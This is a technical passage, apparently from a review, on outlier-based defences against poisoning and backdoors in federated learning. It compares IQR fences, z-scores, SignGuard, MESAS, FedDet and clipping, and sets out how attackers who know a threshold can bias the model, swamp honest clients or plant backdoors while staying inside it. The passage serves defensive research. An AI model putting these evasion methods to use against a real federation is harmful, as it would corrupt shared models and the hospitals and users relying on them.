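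The size of this loss is uncertain, because ARFED sometimes did better on non-IID Fashion-MNIST when it was under attack. With 10% coordinated label flippers it reached 87.7–88.8%, more than plain averaging achieved with no attackers. When attackers sent random parameters or used the partial-knowledge attack, ARFED was more accurate with 20% attackers than with 10%, whether or not they coordinated. This may be because more attackers widen the fences, which then exclude fewer honest clients. Under label flipping, however, accuracy was lower with 20% attackers than with 10%.

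### Stricter thresholds in MURIM

Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) show in *MURIM* that a stricter threshold removes more honest clients. MURIM is a system that rewards clients and tries to exclude those that lie about their privacy settings or computing resources. These clients are not poisoners in the usual sense, but the test for them includes an interquartile-range filter.

The server scores each client's contribution by the size of the update and how well it agrees with the global direction. A score inside the fences counts as 1, one slightly outside as 0.5 and one further out as 0. The server multiplies this value by a similar one based on whether the client's response time fits the resources it reported. It collects this evidence over many rounds and drops clients whose reliability is below a threshold.

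In the main test, 10 of 100 clients were liars. With IID data, the system removed all ten and no honest clients at every threshold from 0.10 to 0.35. The results were different with non-IID data (ADULT is a set of census records for predicting income):

| Dataset | Threshold | Honest clients removed | Liars kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.07 | 0 | 1.0 | 58.1% |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 63.4% |
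| MNIST | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0 | 57.7% |
| ADULT | 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 | 56.3% |
| ADULT | 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 | 46.9% |
| ADULT | 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 | 63.1% |
| ADULT | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 | 58.9% |

On the non-IID version of ADULT, a threshold of 0.20 already removed every malicious client, so raising it only removed more honest ones. A threshold chosen on IID data would work poorly on this version, since 0.30 removed ten honest clients from it but none from the IID version.

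Madabushi and colleagues write that overly strict thresholds reduce accuracy by removing honest clients. The MNIST results fit this claim, but on ADULT, accuracy was highest when the system removed 7.6 honest clients. Accuracy varied too erratically in these tests to show how much wrongful removals lowered it.

### Losing the only holder of a class

The harm is clearest when the filter removes the only client with examples of some class. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious*, tested this with ten clients, two of them malicious. Only one honest client had images of the digit 0 in MNIST, or of aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum and FLAME (a defence that groups models by cosine similarity) never selected this client's model, and the global model could not recognise that client's class.

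On a balanced test set with 100 classes, failing on one rare class would lower overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, and a validation set without that class would show no drop.

Removing an honest client can lower accuracy even if that client holds no unique class. Malkani repeated the training, leaving out one hospital at a time, which is equivalent to a filter removing that hospital in every round. With ordinary weighted averaging, leaving out the largest heart hospital lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. Leaving out the largest skin-image centre lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by 15.9 points, from 54.8% to 38.9%.

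The model's accuracy can fall even more for the excluded hospital's own patients. Depending on the aggregation rule, it fell by up to 34 points in the heart federation and 42 in the skin-image one. A filter that repeatedly excludes an unusual hospital can therefore leave it with a model that works badly for its patients.

### Comparing clients within groups

A small group of honest clients with similar data can look like a group of attackers. Suppose eight city hospitals and two rural ones have these accuracies, with the rural hospitals at 80 and 82:

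80, 82, 90, 90, 91, 91, 92, 92, 93, 93

The lower fence is at 87, so the filter removes both rural hospitals. If a third rural hospital at 81 replaced one of the city hospitals at 90, the fence would drop to 72 and the filter would keep all three rural hospitals. The filter keeps an unusual group, whether honest clients or attackers, only if the group is large enough to shift a quartile.

Comparing rural hospitals only with each other would avoid the problem. *GShield* (2025) takes a similar approach. It clusters updates by cosine similarity and fits a normal distribution to model how honest clients behave.

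However, grouping clients leaves fewer of them to compare in each test. Two or three rural hospitals are too few to estimate a normal range, and if only one client holds a class, the server has no similar client to compare it with. Colluding attackers may also form a group of their own, in which they all look normal. If the server instead groups clients by what they report about themselves, an attacker can choose the group where its update stands out least.

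### Reducing influence instead of excluding clients

If the server reduces a suspicious client's influence instead of removing the client, a mistake does less harm. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) proposes giving flagged clients a lower weight for several rounds. In *FairEquityFL*, Islam (2025) suspends them temporarily and accepts that this gives them less opportunity to participate.

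A model poisoner can offset a lower weight by sending a larger update, so the server also needs to limit update size. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, recommends combining such limits with more cautious filtering when data are non-IID.

Centred clipping limits size without removing anyone. The server starts from a reference point $v$, such as the previous combined update, and shortens any update more than a distance $\tau$ away from it:

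$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

An update at a distance of $5\tau$ keeps its direction relative to $v$, but only a fifth of its length.

In Malkani's tests without attackers, centred clipping did little or no harm to performance. On the skin images, unweighted clipping reached a balanced accuracy of 49.4%, compared with 49.6% for unweighted averaging, 44.3% for the median and 23.2% for Krum. On the heart data, it was 2.5 points better than unweighted averaging.

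Clipping still leaves the attacker some influence. In a federation with breast-cancer records, an attack by the largest region lowered the model's score by 8.7 points more than the loss of that region's honest data alone. Giving every hospital equal weight also lowered the score on the skin images, where unweighted averaging scored about five points below the 54.8% for weighted averaging. Weighted clipping reached 54.6%, but an attack by the largest centre then did 16.1 points of damage, compared with 2.9 for unweighted clipping.

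### A second vote on flagged clients

Jiang and colleagues let clients vote to readmit models that the filter rejects. The server first selects the five models closest to the rest, as Multi-Krum does. It sends the other models to all the clients, which test them on their own data. Each client votes for the models that are at least as accurate as the global model, and the server readmits those with more than half of the votes. A reinforcement-learning model sets the weight of each readmitted model.

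The table shows how often the best version of the system included the only holder of the digit 0, and how often it included malicious models:

| Attack | Holder of the rare class included | Malicious models included |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 98.9% | 0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 76.0% | 8.5% |
| Min-Max | 73.5% | 10.3% |
| Fang | 64.0% | 14.6% |

The Fang attack tailors malicious models to the server's selection rule. Multi-Krum never included the rare client and accepted more malicious models, between 17% and 35%, under the three stronger attacks. Surprisingly, the voting system accepted fewer, even though a second vote should only add models to those the filter has already accepted.

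The vote depends on suitable test data. Jiang and colleagues gave every client extra test images covering all the classes, including the rare one. Without 0s to test on, most voters would have had no reason to readmit the only client whose model could recognise them. The method also requires most voters to be honest, and it shares the rejected models with all clients, which could reveal private information about the training data. A backdoored model with ordinary accuracy could still win the vote.

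### Scores that allow for uneven data

The server can also choose a score that depends less on the composition of a client's data. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Horus, a system that uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Clients leave a layer's original weights unchanged and train a small correction, the product $BA$ of two narrow matrices. In preliminary tests, $A$ was much more stable than $B$ across rounds and clients.

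Horus therefore scores clients only on $A$, using its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its main directions. A client gets a high score if these values are much more concentrated or more evenly spread than the round's average.

The cut-off is the 95th percentile of the scores, so Horus removes clients even when nobody is attacking. The experiments had ten clients per round, two of them malicious. With the usual interpolation, only the highest of ten scores is above the 95th percentile, so the filter would miss at least one attacker in every round. Horus still had the best accuracy in 49 of 54 tests. Much of this probably came from other parts of the system, such as combining only two layers and giving more weight to clients whose updates align with the global direction. This weighting may also reduce the influence of honest clients with rare data.

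FUSE instead assumes that when clients' data are uneven, they often differ mainly in their mix of classes. From 20 trusted examples per class, the server calculates the update that each class alone would produce. It then finds the mixture of these updates, with no negative amounts, that best matches the client's update. An honest client with only 3s and 8s should match a mixture of those two classes, however rare that combination is. The server first rejects clients whose mixture is implausibly large, then those whose updates fit no mixture well.

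On the four datasets, FUSE rejected 0% to 9.7% of the high-loss honest contributions and 86% to 99.8% of the malicious ones. The 9.7% came from a dataset of news articles. On that dataset, under the attack A Little Is Enough, FUSE rejected 68% of the high-loss honest contributions and none of the malicious ones.

The method assumes that each class looks much the same at every client, which may not be true of hospitals with different scanners. The operator must also set the number of clients to reject. Sun and colleagues kept this number at four while reducing the number of attackers on MNIST from four to zero. Accuracy remained stable, but as the attackers decreased, the server rejected honest clients instead. In the worst case, the share of honest clients' loss-weighted influence that the server kept fell from 84% to 61%.

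## What an attacker who knows the threshold can still do

The server accepts any update that scores within the cut-off, so an attacker who knows the rule can craft updates that do. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* notes that current attacks use updates tuned to pass common defences. A filter's detection rate is then a poor measure of how well it protects the model, because the filter accepts the attacker's clients. Calculating how far the accepted clients can move the model is more useful.

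### The bias that a cut-off permits

Suppose the honest clients' values for one parameter have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the server gives all accepted clients equal weight. If 20% of the accepted clients have values $1.5\sigma$ above the honest mean, the average moves by

$$0.2 \times 1.5\sigma = 0.3\sigma.$$

In a large round, these clients each have a z-score of only about 1.1, so a filter that tests this parameter with a cut-off of 2 or 3 accepts them all.

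For comparison, the mean of 100 honest clients has a sampling error of $\sigma/\sqrt{100} = 0.1\sigma$. This error is random and changes sign from round to round, so it partly cancels. The bias always points the same way. Over $T$ rounds it adds up to $0.3\sigma T$, while the typical size of the summed errors is $0.1\sigma\sqrt{T}$:

| Rounds | Accumulated bias | Accumulated sampling error |
|---|---|---|
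| 1 | $0.3\sigma$ | $0.1\sigma$ |
| 10 | $3\sigma$ | $0.3\sigma$ |
| 100 | $30\sigma$ | $1\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $300\sigma$ | $3.2\sigma$ |

The calculation assumes that the spread stays constant, that the same share of attackers passes in every round and pushes in the same direction, and that honest errors are independent between rounds. It also assumes that honest clients do not correct the bias, but in real training their updates pull a parameter back as it moves away from its best value.

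If honest updates close a tenth of the gap in each round, the parameter settles $0.3\sigma/0.1 = 3\sigma$ from its best value, where their pull cancels the bias. Sampling error alone would leave it about $0.23\sigma$ away. If honest updates close a hundredth of the gap, the distance is $30\sigma$ with the bias and $0.7\sigma$ from sampling error alone. The growth with $T$ therefore applies to the early rounds, and the lasting error depends on how strongly honest clients correct it.

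Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers every rule whose result doesn't depend on which client sent which update, including the median, Krum, and fences or z-scores applied to one round at a time. For any such rule, there are training problems on which an error of at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

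remains after any number of rounds. Here $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, which determines the strength of the honest pull. The proof requires at least $4(1 + \ln t)$ malicious clients for $t$ rounds, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it doesn't apply directly to a federation of ten hospitals.

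The effect also appears in small experiments. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten clients, four of them malicious. Malicious updates that stayed within the spread of the honest ones reduced accuracy from 91.7% to between 21% and 33% under four earlier defences.

### Why a wide honest spread gives more room

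A cut-off measured in standard deviations widens as the honest clients' updates become more varied. If $\sigma$ doubles, the largest bias an attacker can add without being filtered also doubles, although every z-score stays the same. Non-IID data increase $\sigma$, and so do small batches, because each gradient then depends on fewer examples.

The bias does the most damage where the spread is large compared with the honest mean. If honest clients' updates raise a parameter by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a bias of $0.3\sigma$ in the other direction reduces the increase to 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the change becomes −0.05, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

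A stricter cut-off reduces the bias but removes more honest clients. A two-sided filter that excludes attackers at $1.5\sigma$ would also remove about 13% of honest clients in a large round with normally distributed values. Testing the length of the whole update is more effective against a uniform shift. Attackers who were $1.5\sigma$ from the honest mean on every parameter would be about 1.5 times as far from it as a typical honest client. To match the honest distance, they could average only about $1\sigma$ per parameter, which limits the bias to $0.2\sigma$. Such a test still permits larger shifts in a few parameters.

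No aggregation rule can fully avoid this dependence on spread. Let $\rho^2$ be the average squared distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues show that in the worst case, every rule has an expected squared error of at least $\delta\rho^2$ in a single round. With 20% malicious clients, this is an error of about $0.45\rho$, and adding clients in the same proportions doesn't reduce it.

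### What an accuracy score cannot see

A filter that scores clients by validation accuracy limits only damage that lowers that accuracy. A backdoor causes errors on images that contain its trigger, so if the validation set has no such images, a backdoored model can score as well as one from an honest client.

Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, compared honest and backdoored models on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The honest clients' models averaged 57.58% accuracy and the backdoored models 57.84%. On images with the trigger, the backdoored models gave the attacker's chosen label 85% of the time, compared with 5% for honest models. A filter that removed the least accurate clients would have been no more likely to remove attackers than honest clients.

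A larger validation set helps only if it contains the trigger often enough. When the trigger is a natural feature, such as the green colour of a car, the set may contain some examples by chance. If 10 of 10,000 validation images show green cars, misclassifying all ten lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 0.4 points for a model with 80% accuracy on a set of that size.

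An attacker can also avoid being flagged by confining errors to one class. In the earlier example with ten clients, the median accuracy is 90.5% and the lower fence is 85.5%, so a client with the median accuracy can lose five points without being flagged. If the validation set has ten equally common classes, each class accounts for ten points of accuracy, so the client's model could misread half of all 4s as 7s.

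The robust z-score with a cut-off of 3.5 allows a 7.8-point drop in accuracy in the same example. With 100 classes, either rule would accept a model that fails on an entire class. Testing each class separately makes such failures easier to detect, although per-class accuracies are noisy.

One such client among ten will probably have little effect on the global model, because averaging dilutes its errors. But the fence stays at 85.5 even if a second client has the same accuracy, so the filter accepts both.

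### Moving the cut-off against honest clients

A coordinated group can also make the filter remove honest clients, which is deliberate swamping. In the earlier swamping example, three malicious clients with accuracies of exactly 90% drew the quartiles together, and the filter removed an honest client at 85%.

The table extends this example to a large round in which honest scores are normally distributed and every attacker has the median score. It gives the share of honest clients that each two-sided rule removes:

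| Share of attackers | Fences at 1.5 IQR | Robust z-score, cut-off 3.5 | Three sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 14% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 27% | 2.0% |

The three-sigma rule is the easiest of the three to mask but the least affected by swamping at 20% or more. The interquartile range and the MAD measure the spread of the middle scores, which shrinks when attackers crowd into the middle. The standard deviation shrinks less because it still reflects the honest clients further out.

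Swamping, in which the filter rejects honest clients as outliers, increases the attackers' share of the average. When 40% of clients are attackers and the filter uses interquartile-range fences, attackers become the majority, at 53% of the clients that remain. When 20% are attackers, their share rises only to 21%.

Removing honest clients also changes the average directly, because their data no longer count. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, derive a limit for this effect. Let $\kappa$ be the largest distance between the expected gradient of any one client and that of all clients together. Apart from sampling error, leaving out a share $\beta$ of the clients shifts the average by at most

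$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\kappa.$$

Wrongly removing a fifth of the clients causes a shift of $0.25\kappa$. With IID data, $\kappa$ is zero, so wrongful removals cause no such shift, but with uneven data they can bias the model even if every remaining client is honest.

A minimum spread, like the one suggested earlier for a MAD of zero, would prevent the cut-off from narrowing this far. The operator could base it on the usual spread in attack-free rounds, if any are available, and would need to update it during training because honest clients' scores usually become more similar.

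Attackers can sometimes make a defence reject honest clients even when they cannot change the reference it compares clients with. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested FLTrust, a defence that weights each client by its similarity to a model the server trains on its own trusted data. Under an adapted attack, seven of eleven honest clients received a weight of zero, and malicious clients received higher weights than honest ones. The backdoor had little success in this test, but the global model learned more slowly.

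### Counting signs

SignGuard, the defence proposed by Xu, Huang and colleagues, uses a property of updates that distance and cosine similarity do not capture. They analyse A Little Is Enough, an attack that keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, and prove that such an update can be closer to the honest average, in both distance and direction, than some honest updates are. A filter that removes the most distant clients may therefore remove an honest client first.

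The attack still changes the signs of many values in the malicious updates. For most parameters of a neural network, the standard deviation across honest clients' updates is larger than the mean, so even a small shift turns many positive values negative. The malicious updates then have a different share of positive values from honest ones, although no single value is extreme.

SignGuard applies two filters to the updates in each round:

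1. It computes the length of every update and keeps those between 0.1 and 3 times the median length.
2. It picks a random 10% of the parameters and calculates the shares of positive, negative and zero values for each client. It groups clients with similar shares and keeps the largest group.
3. It averages the updates that pass both filters, after shortening any that are longer than the median.

The main tests had 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, with evenly mixed data. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, SignGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.6% for Multi-Krum and 27.4% for the median. Plain averaging without an attack reached 93.2%. SignGuard accepted none of the malicious updates in this test and excluded about 5% of the honest ones.

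SignGuard did worse against simple sign reversal, because about half of the values in an honest update for this network are positive. It accepted 39% of the malicious updates and excluded 31% of the honest ones, and accuracy fell to 88.6%. A variant that also uses cosine similarity accepted only 10% of the malicious updates and raised accuracy to 92.5%. However, this variant excluded more than a fifth of the honest updates under every attack for which the paper reports exclusion rates.

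Counting signs helps against attacks designed to match the distances typical of honest updates. An attacker who knows about SignGuard could try to match the signs as well, but Xu, Huang and colleagues leave tests of this to future work. LASA, a later system, also relies on signs, combining the share of positive values with update length.

### Testing several statistics at once

MESAS, by Krauß and Dmitrienko, makes evasion harder by requiring an attacker to match six statistics at once: the Euclidean and cosine distances from the global model, the number of parameters that increased, the variance of the parameters, and the largest and smallest non-zero changes. The server computes them for the whole model and for each layer.

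For each statistic, the server splits the clients at the median and measures how far the values on each side lie from it. If every client is honest, the two sides should look similar, but a group of attackers on one side makes them differ. The server compares the means, variances and overall distributions of the two sides with three statistical tests, and uses a three-sigma rule to detect single outliers. When a test detects a significant difference, the server divides the values into two clusters and removes the clients in the smaller one. It repeats this until no test detects anything.

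The three-sigma rule can't have contributed much when nine of 20 clients were malicious, because nine colluders can't all have z-scores above 1.1. The other tests check for a difference between two groups, so a large group of attackers doesn't mask itself in the same way.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, MESAS reduced the backdoor's success rate from 43% to 2%. When the data was so uneven that some clients had no examples of certain classes, the backdoor worked 77% of the time without a defence, 2% with MESAS, and at least 53% with the other defences tested.

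Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried to evade their own filter. Their attackers could match four of the six statistics at once, but the filter then detected them by the variance and the number of increased parameters. This is better evidence than a test against attackers who ignore the filter, although it shows only that these attempts failed. Krauß and Dmitrienko acknowledge that better optimisation methods may succeed.

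With so many tests, honest clients can also fail some of them. For a model with 18 layers, applying three tests to six statistics takes 342 comparisons in every pass. If each test had a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, its significance level, about three would give a false alarm in an average round without attackers. Honest clients' distances often have a long upper tail, which makes the two sides of the median differ even without an attack. Krauß and Dmitrienko say that the right significance levels depend on the data and may need adjusting for new tasks.

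The MESAS paper reports that the defense doesn't slow training when nobody attacks. But in one backdoor test, it removed about nine of the eleven honest clients along with all the attackers. The paper attributes this to a single honest outlier in a round where almost half of the clients were malicious. The backdoor failed because the two remaining clients were honest, but an operator whose clients have uneven data could lose most of the useful contributions in such a round.

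All six statistics also describe only the update, so false data that produce an ordinary update can still pass. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), on detecting anomalies in water systems, adds a check on the sensor data. In the tests, the check rejected all four kinds of false data but accepted all four kinds of altered updates, because the data behind those updates were genuine. The paper therefore recommends using the check with a robust aggregation rule.

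### Limiting what each client can gain

Yang, Gu and He designed FedDet to resist attackers who know the aggregation rule (*A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks*). It accepts every client but limits what each can gain from an extreme update. The server splits each update into layers, rescales every layer to the median length for that layer, and averages the results. This prevents an attacker from hiding a disproportionately large change in a small layer, and honest clients with rare data are still included in the average.

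The rescaling limits an update's length but not its direction, so reversed updates still slow training. It also enlarges short updates, which can amplify noise from a client that learned almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues tested FedDet with 24 or 25 clients against attacks tailored to it. The table gives approximate accuracy under the most damaging of these:

| Dataset | 12.5% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
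|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 52% | 41% | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 37% | Not reported | 15% |

Without an attack, FedDet reached about 60% accuracy on FEMNIST. When 20% of clients were malicious, it did better than Krum, which reached about 30%, but worse than Multi-Krum. The 15% on CIFAR-10 is only slightly better than guessing among ten classes.

These attackers could see every honest update. When they had to estimate honest updates from their own data, accuracy was about 60% on FEMNIST with 12.5% malicious clients and 30% on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients. Yang and colleagues consider this weaker attacker more realistic. Keeping individual updates confidential therefore appears to help, even if the rule is public.

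### When staying inside the threshold limits the harm

Simple filters arguably still help against an attacker who knows the threshold, because staying inside it limits the harm the attacker can do in each round. Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple case. If the server shortens every update to a length of at most $\rho$, and all honest updates are already shorter than that, a share $\delta$ of malicious clients contributes at most $\delta\rho$ to the average.

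Whether this protects the model depends heavily on $\delta$. Take malicious clients at $1.5\sigma$ again, with honest updates that close a tenth of the gap in each round:

| Clients in the round | Malicious share | Lasting bias | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | $0.15\sigma$ | $0.23\sigma$ |
| 10 | 10% | $1.5\sigma$ | $0.7\sigma$ |
| 100 | 20% | $3\sigma$ | $0.2\sigma$ |

When 1% of clients attack, the bias is smaller than the error that training already tolerates. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly found that simple defences usually keep the loss in accuracy below one point at that level. They also argue that capping the number of examples per client is a strong defence against data poisoning, because more false data generally produce larger updates. For federations of organisations, they found data poisoning ineffective even against plain averaging, and they consider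 model poisoning unlikely because the clients have contracts and professionally maintained software. The table suggests that the limit on each round would give much less protection if one of ten hospitals were compromised.

The limit is also more reliable if attackers cannot influence the threshold. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this for training on a single dataset, where the defender removes outliers before fitting a classifier. They calculated approximate upper limits on the error any attack could cause. For distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 with 30% poisoned data, the limit was 7% if the filter used the true centre of each class. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. A fence computed from the current round's scores has the same weakness, which a cut-off fixed in attack-free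 runs avoids.

Even a fixed threshold didn't protect every task. On film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which leave an attacker more room inside the threshold. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) proves that a small enough threshold can make some of an attacker's goals impossible, however much poisoned data it sends. But a threshold that small may exclude a lot of honest data.

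A limit on accumulated deviations works better against a steady bias than a limit on each round's deviation. In SafeguardSGD, the server adds up each client's gradients over two time windows and removes clients whose sums are too far from those of the majority. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who designed the system, prove that attackers who stay within suitable thresholds have a negligible effect on how quickly training converges.

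In the experiments, an attack tuned to the thresholds lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 89.3%, and the system caught no attackers. A slightly stronger version led to some removals, and accuracy returned to about 92%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the tuned attack left accuracy at 60%, compared with about 68% under attacks that the system could detect.

The proof assumes that all clients draw from the same data, that honest noise is bounded, and that the malicious clients stay the same within each window. The first assumption fails with non-IID data, where honest clients' sums can drift steadily too. The experiments also required a trial run on an honest client to set the thresholds.

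Karimireddy and colleagues shrink the honest spread by having each client send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum. If the average keeps 90% of its previous value in each round, independent noise falls to about 23% of its original standard deviation. The same cut-off then permits a bias of about $0.07\sigma$ instead of $0.3\sigma$. In their CIFAR-10 tests with 25 clients, momentum generally improved all the aggregation rules, and centred clipping with momentum came close to attack-free accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack.

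This protection also depends on the same clients remaining malicious throughout training. In a three-client simulation, *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) found that momentum can fail when the malicious client changes during training. To deal with rounds in which attackers outnumber honest clients, *DROP* (2025) uses a penalty score that rises when a client looks suspicious and falls when it behaves well, but never below zero, so a client can't offset a later attack by behaving well beforehand.

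Limits on each update give the least assurance against backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out of their study. In one test by Krauß and Dmitrienko, with nine of 20 clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 62% of triggered images both with no defence and with a cap on update length. The backdoored updates were no longer than ordinary ones, so the cap barely shortened them.

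## Testing a filter and deciding whether to use it

An operator can test a filter before deployment by dividing a dataset among simulated clients and making some of them malicious. The simulation should have as many clients per round as the planned federation, because a cut-off that works with 100 clients may be unable to flag any client when there are only ten.

### A test procedure

1. Train without attackers, once with plain averaging and once with the filter. Record which honest contributions the filter removes and how much accuracy the global model loses. If these runs also serve to calibrate the cut-off, measure the false-positive rate on fresh ones.
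2. Repeat this with non-IID data. A natural division, such as by hospital or by writer, is best. Otherwise, draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α makes the mixes more uneven as it gets smaller, and try several values.
3. Add attackers, starting with one and going past the rule's breakdown point. With ten clients, this means at least three attackers for interquartile-range fences and five for a robust z-score. Fix the number per round at first, to check the results against the arithmetic, and then select clients at random if the real server will do so.
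4. Tell the attackers the rule. They should try to do as much damage as they can inside the cut-off, to push honest clients outside it, and to plant a backdoor.
5. Repeat every test with several random seeds, so that the initial model, the division of the data and the choice of malicious clients all vary.

Detecting a small difference between filters takes many seeds. Suppose final accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. With five seeds per filter, the difference between two filters has a standard error of $1.5\sqrt{2/5} = 0.95$ points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points takes 18 seeds per filter. Running both filters on the same seeds helps, because some of the variation cancels.

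Low false-positive rates are also hard to establish. A filter that removes 1% of honest contributions on average has a 5% chance of removing none in a test of 300. The test is weaker evidence if the 300 contributions come from ten clients over 30 rounds, because the same clients recur.

### What to report

The two basic measures are the detection rate (the share of malicious contributions that the filter removes) and the false-positive rate. Precision (the share of flagged contributions that are malicious) is hard to interpret without the number of attackers in the test.

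An evaluation should compare the final model's accuracy with three baselines: plain averaging without an attack, plain averaging under the same attack, and averaging over the honest clients alone. The last baseline shows what a perfect filter would achieve. A filter that falls short of it has either missed attackers or excluded useful data from honest clients.

Overall accuracy can hide large losses, so the operator should also report accuracy for the worst class and the worst-served client. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and attacked a server that used the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, better than the 43% under the same attack on balanced data, but the average of the ten class accuracies was only 27%. The overall figure was higher because the model still recognised the one large class 64% of the time.

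For a backdoor, attack success is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's label. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, averages this share over the last 30 rounds of the attack because it fluctuates. It also counts how many rounds the backdoor survives after the attack stops. An operator should also measure attack success before the attack, since some triggers already make a clean model produce the attacker's label.

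### Six faults in published tests

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common faults in how researchers test them. They then retested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover.

| Fault | Share of papers | Result of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | About 30% | The trimmed mean lost at most 2 points under attack on MNIST, but up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
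| Evenly mixed data | About 50% | On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | An attack on MNIST cost 15 points over 2,000 slow rounds, but 2 points over 50 rounds of FedAvg |
| No test with very many clients | 76% | With about 340,000 clients, less than 2% attackers had no effect on plain averaging |
| Simple attacks only | About 40% | FLDetector missed many attackers or removed many honest clients |
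| No accuracy figures per client | 96% | Under attack, most clients were below the global accuracy of 66% |

Not all of the faults make the defences look better than they are. Slow training gives attackers more rounds to do damage, and small federations where 20% of clients are attackers make plain averaging look weaker than it would be with hundreds of thousands of phones.

The term "non-IID" also describes very different tests. Khan and colleagues compared Dirichlet splits with another common method, which forms groups of clients with similar data. At the most uneven settings, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy with the grouped split and 59% with the Dirichlet split. Clients in the Dirichlet split differed more in their classes and amounts of data, as real clients do, so malicious updates were harder to distinguish.

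FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST under a standard attack, even after the researchers added slight noise to the data. On FEMNIST, which contains handwriting from different people, it missed every attacker. When Khan and colleagues adapted the attack to FLDetector, it also missed every attacker on MNIST with FedAvg and two-thirds of them on CIFAR-10.

In one of these tests, on Fashion-MNIST with slow training, FLDetector caught 70% of the attackers but also removed 62% of the honest clients. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, that leaves 6 attackers and about 30 honest clients. The filter therefore discarded most of the honest data while reducing the attackers' share only from 20% to 16%.

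The FedRecover retest shows why a simple baseline is useful. Retraining from scratch for 40 rounds gave about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached about 76% with the same number of exact client updates. FedRecover also depends on good detection. When the detector missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest clients, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy, barely above the poisoned model's 66%.

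Zhang and colleagues, who built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, likewise object that researchers test most defences in isolation against only a few attacks. They note that Krum and the median stop crude attacks such as random updates and reversed signs, but that these attacks still notably affect basic outlier detection.

### High detection rates with a damaged model

Dao and colleagues put defences through a common test on CIFAR-10. Ten of 100 clients were malicious, the data were uneven, and the server drew ten clients per round. The attack lasted 300 rounds and began after the model had converged. The table gives results (%) for a fixed trigger and for IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger against the global model:

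| Defence | Fixed trigger: attackers found | Fixed trigger: correct flags | Fixed trigger: backdoor success | IBA: attackers found | IBA: backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58 | – | 100 |
| FLAME | 12 | 4 | 84 | 11 | 100 |
| FLDetector | 20 | 40 | 52 | 20 | 100 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 67 | 11 | 82 | 99 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 83 | 83 | 12 | 82 | 100 |

BackdoorIndicator found 99% of the malicious updates under IBA, yet the backdoor worked every time, partly because the trigger already worked on up to 60% of images before any client sent a poisoned update. Filtering updates cannot remove that weakness, because it came from honest training.

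The detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged every client would find all the attackers. About 15% of that detector's flags would be correct, since rounds with at least one attacker have an average of about 1.5 malicious clients out of ten. Under IBA, 13.5% of BackdoorIndicator's flags were correct, so it apparently flagged nearly everyone. Its figures for the fixed trigger imply that it accepted fewer than one client per attacked round on average, and that it accepted more malicious clients than honest ones.

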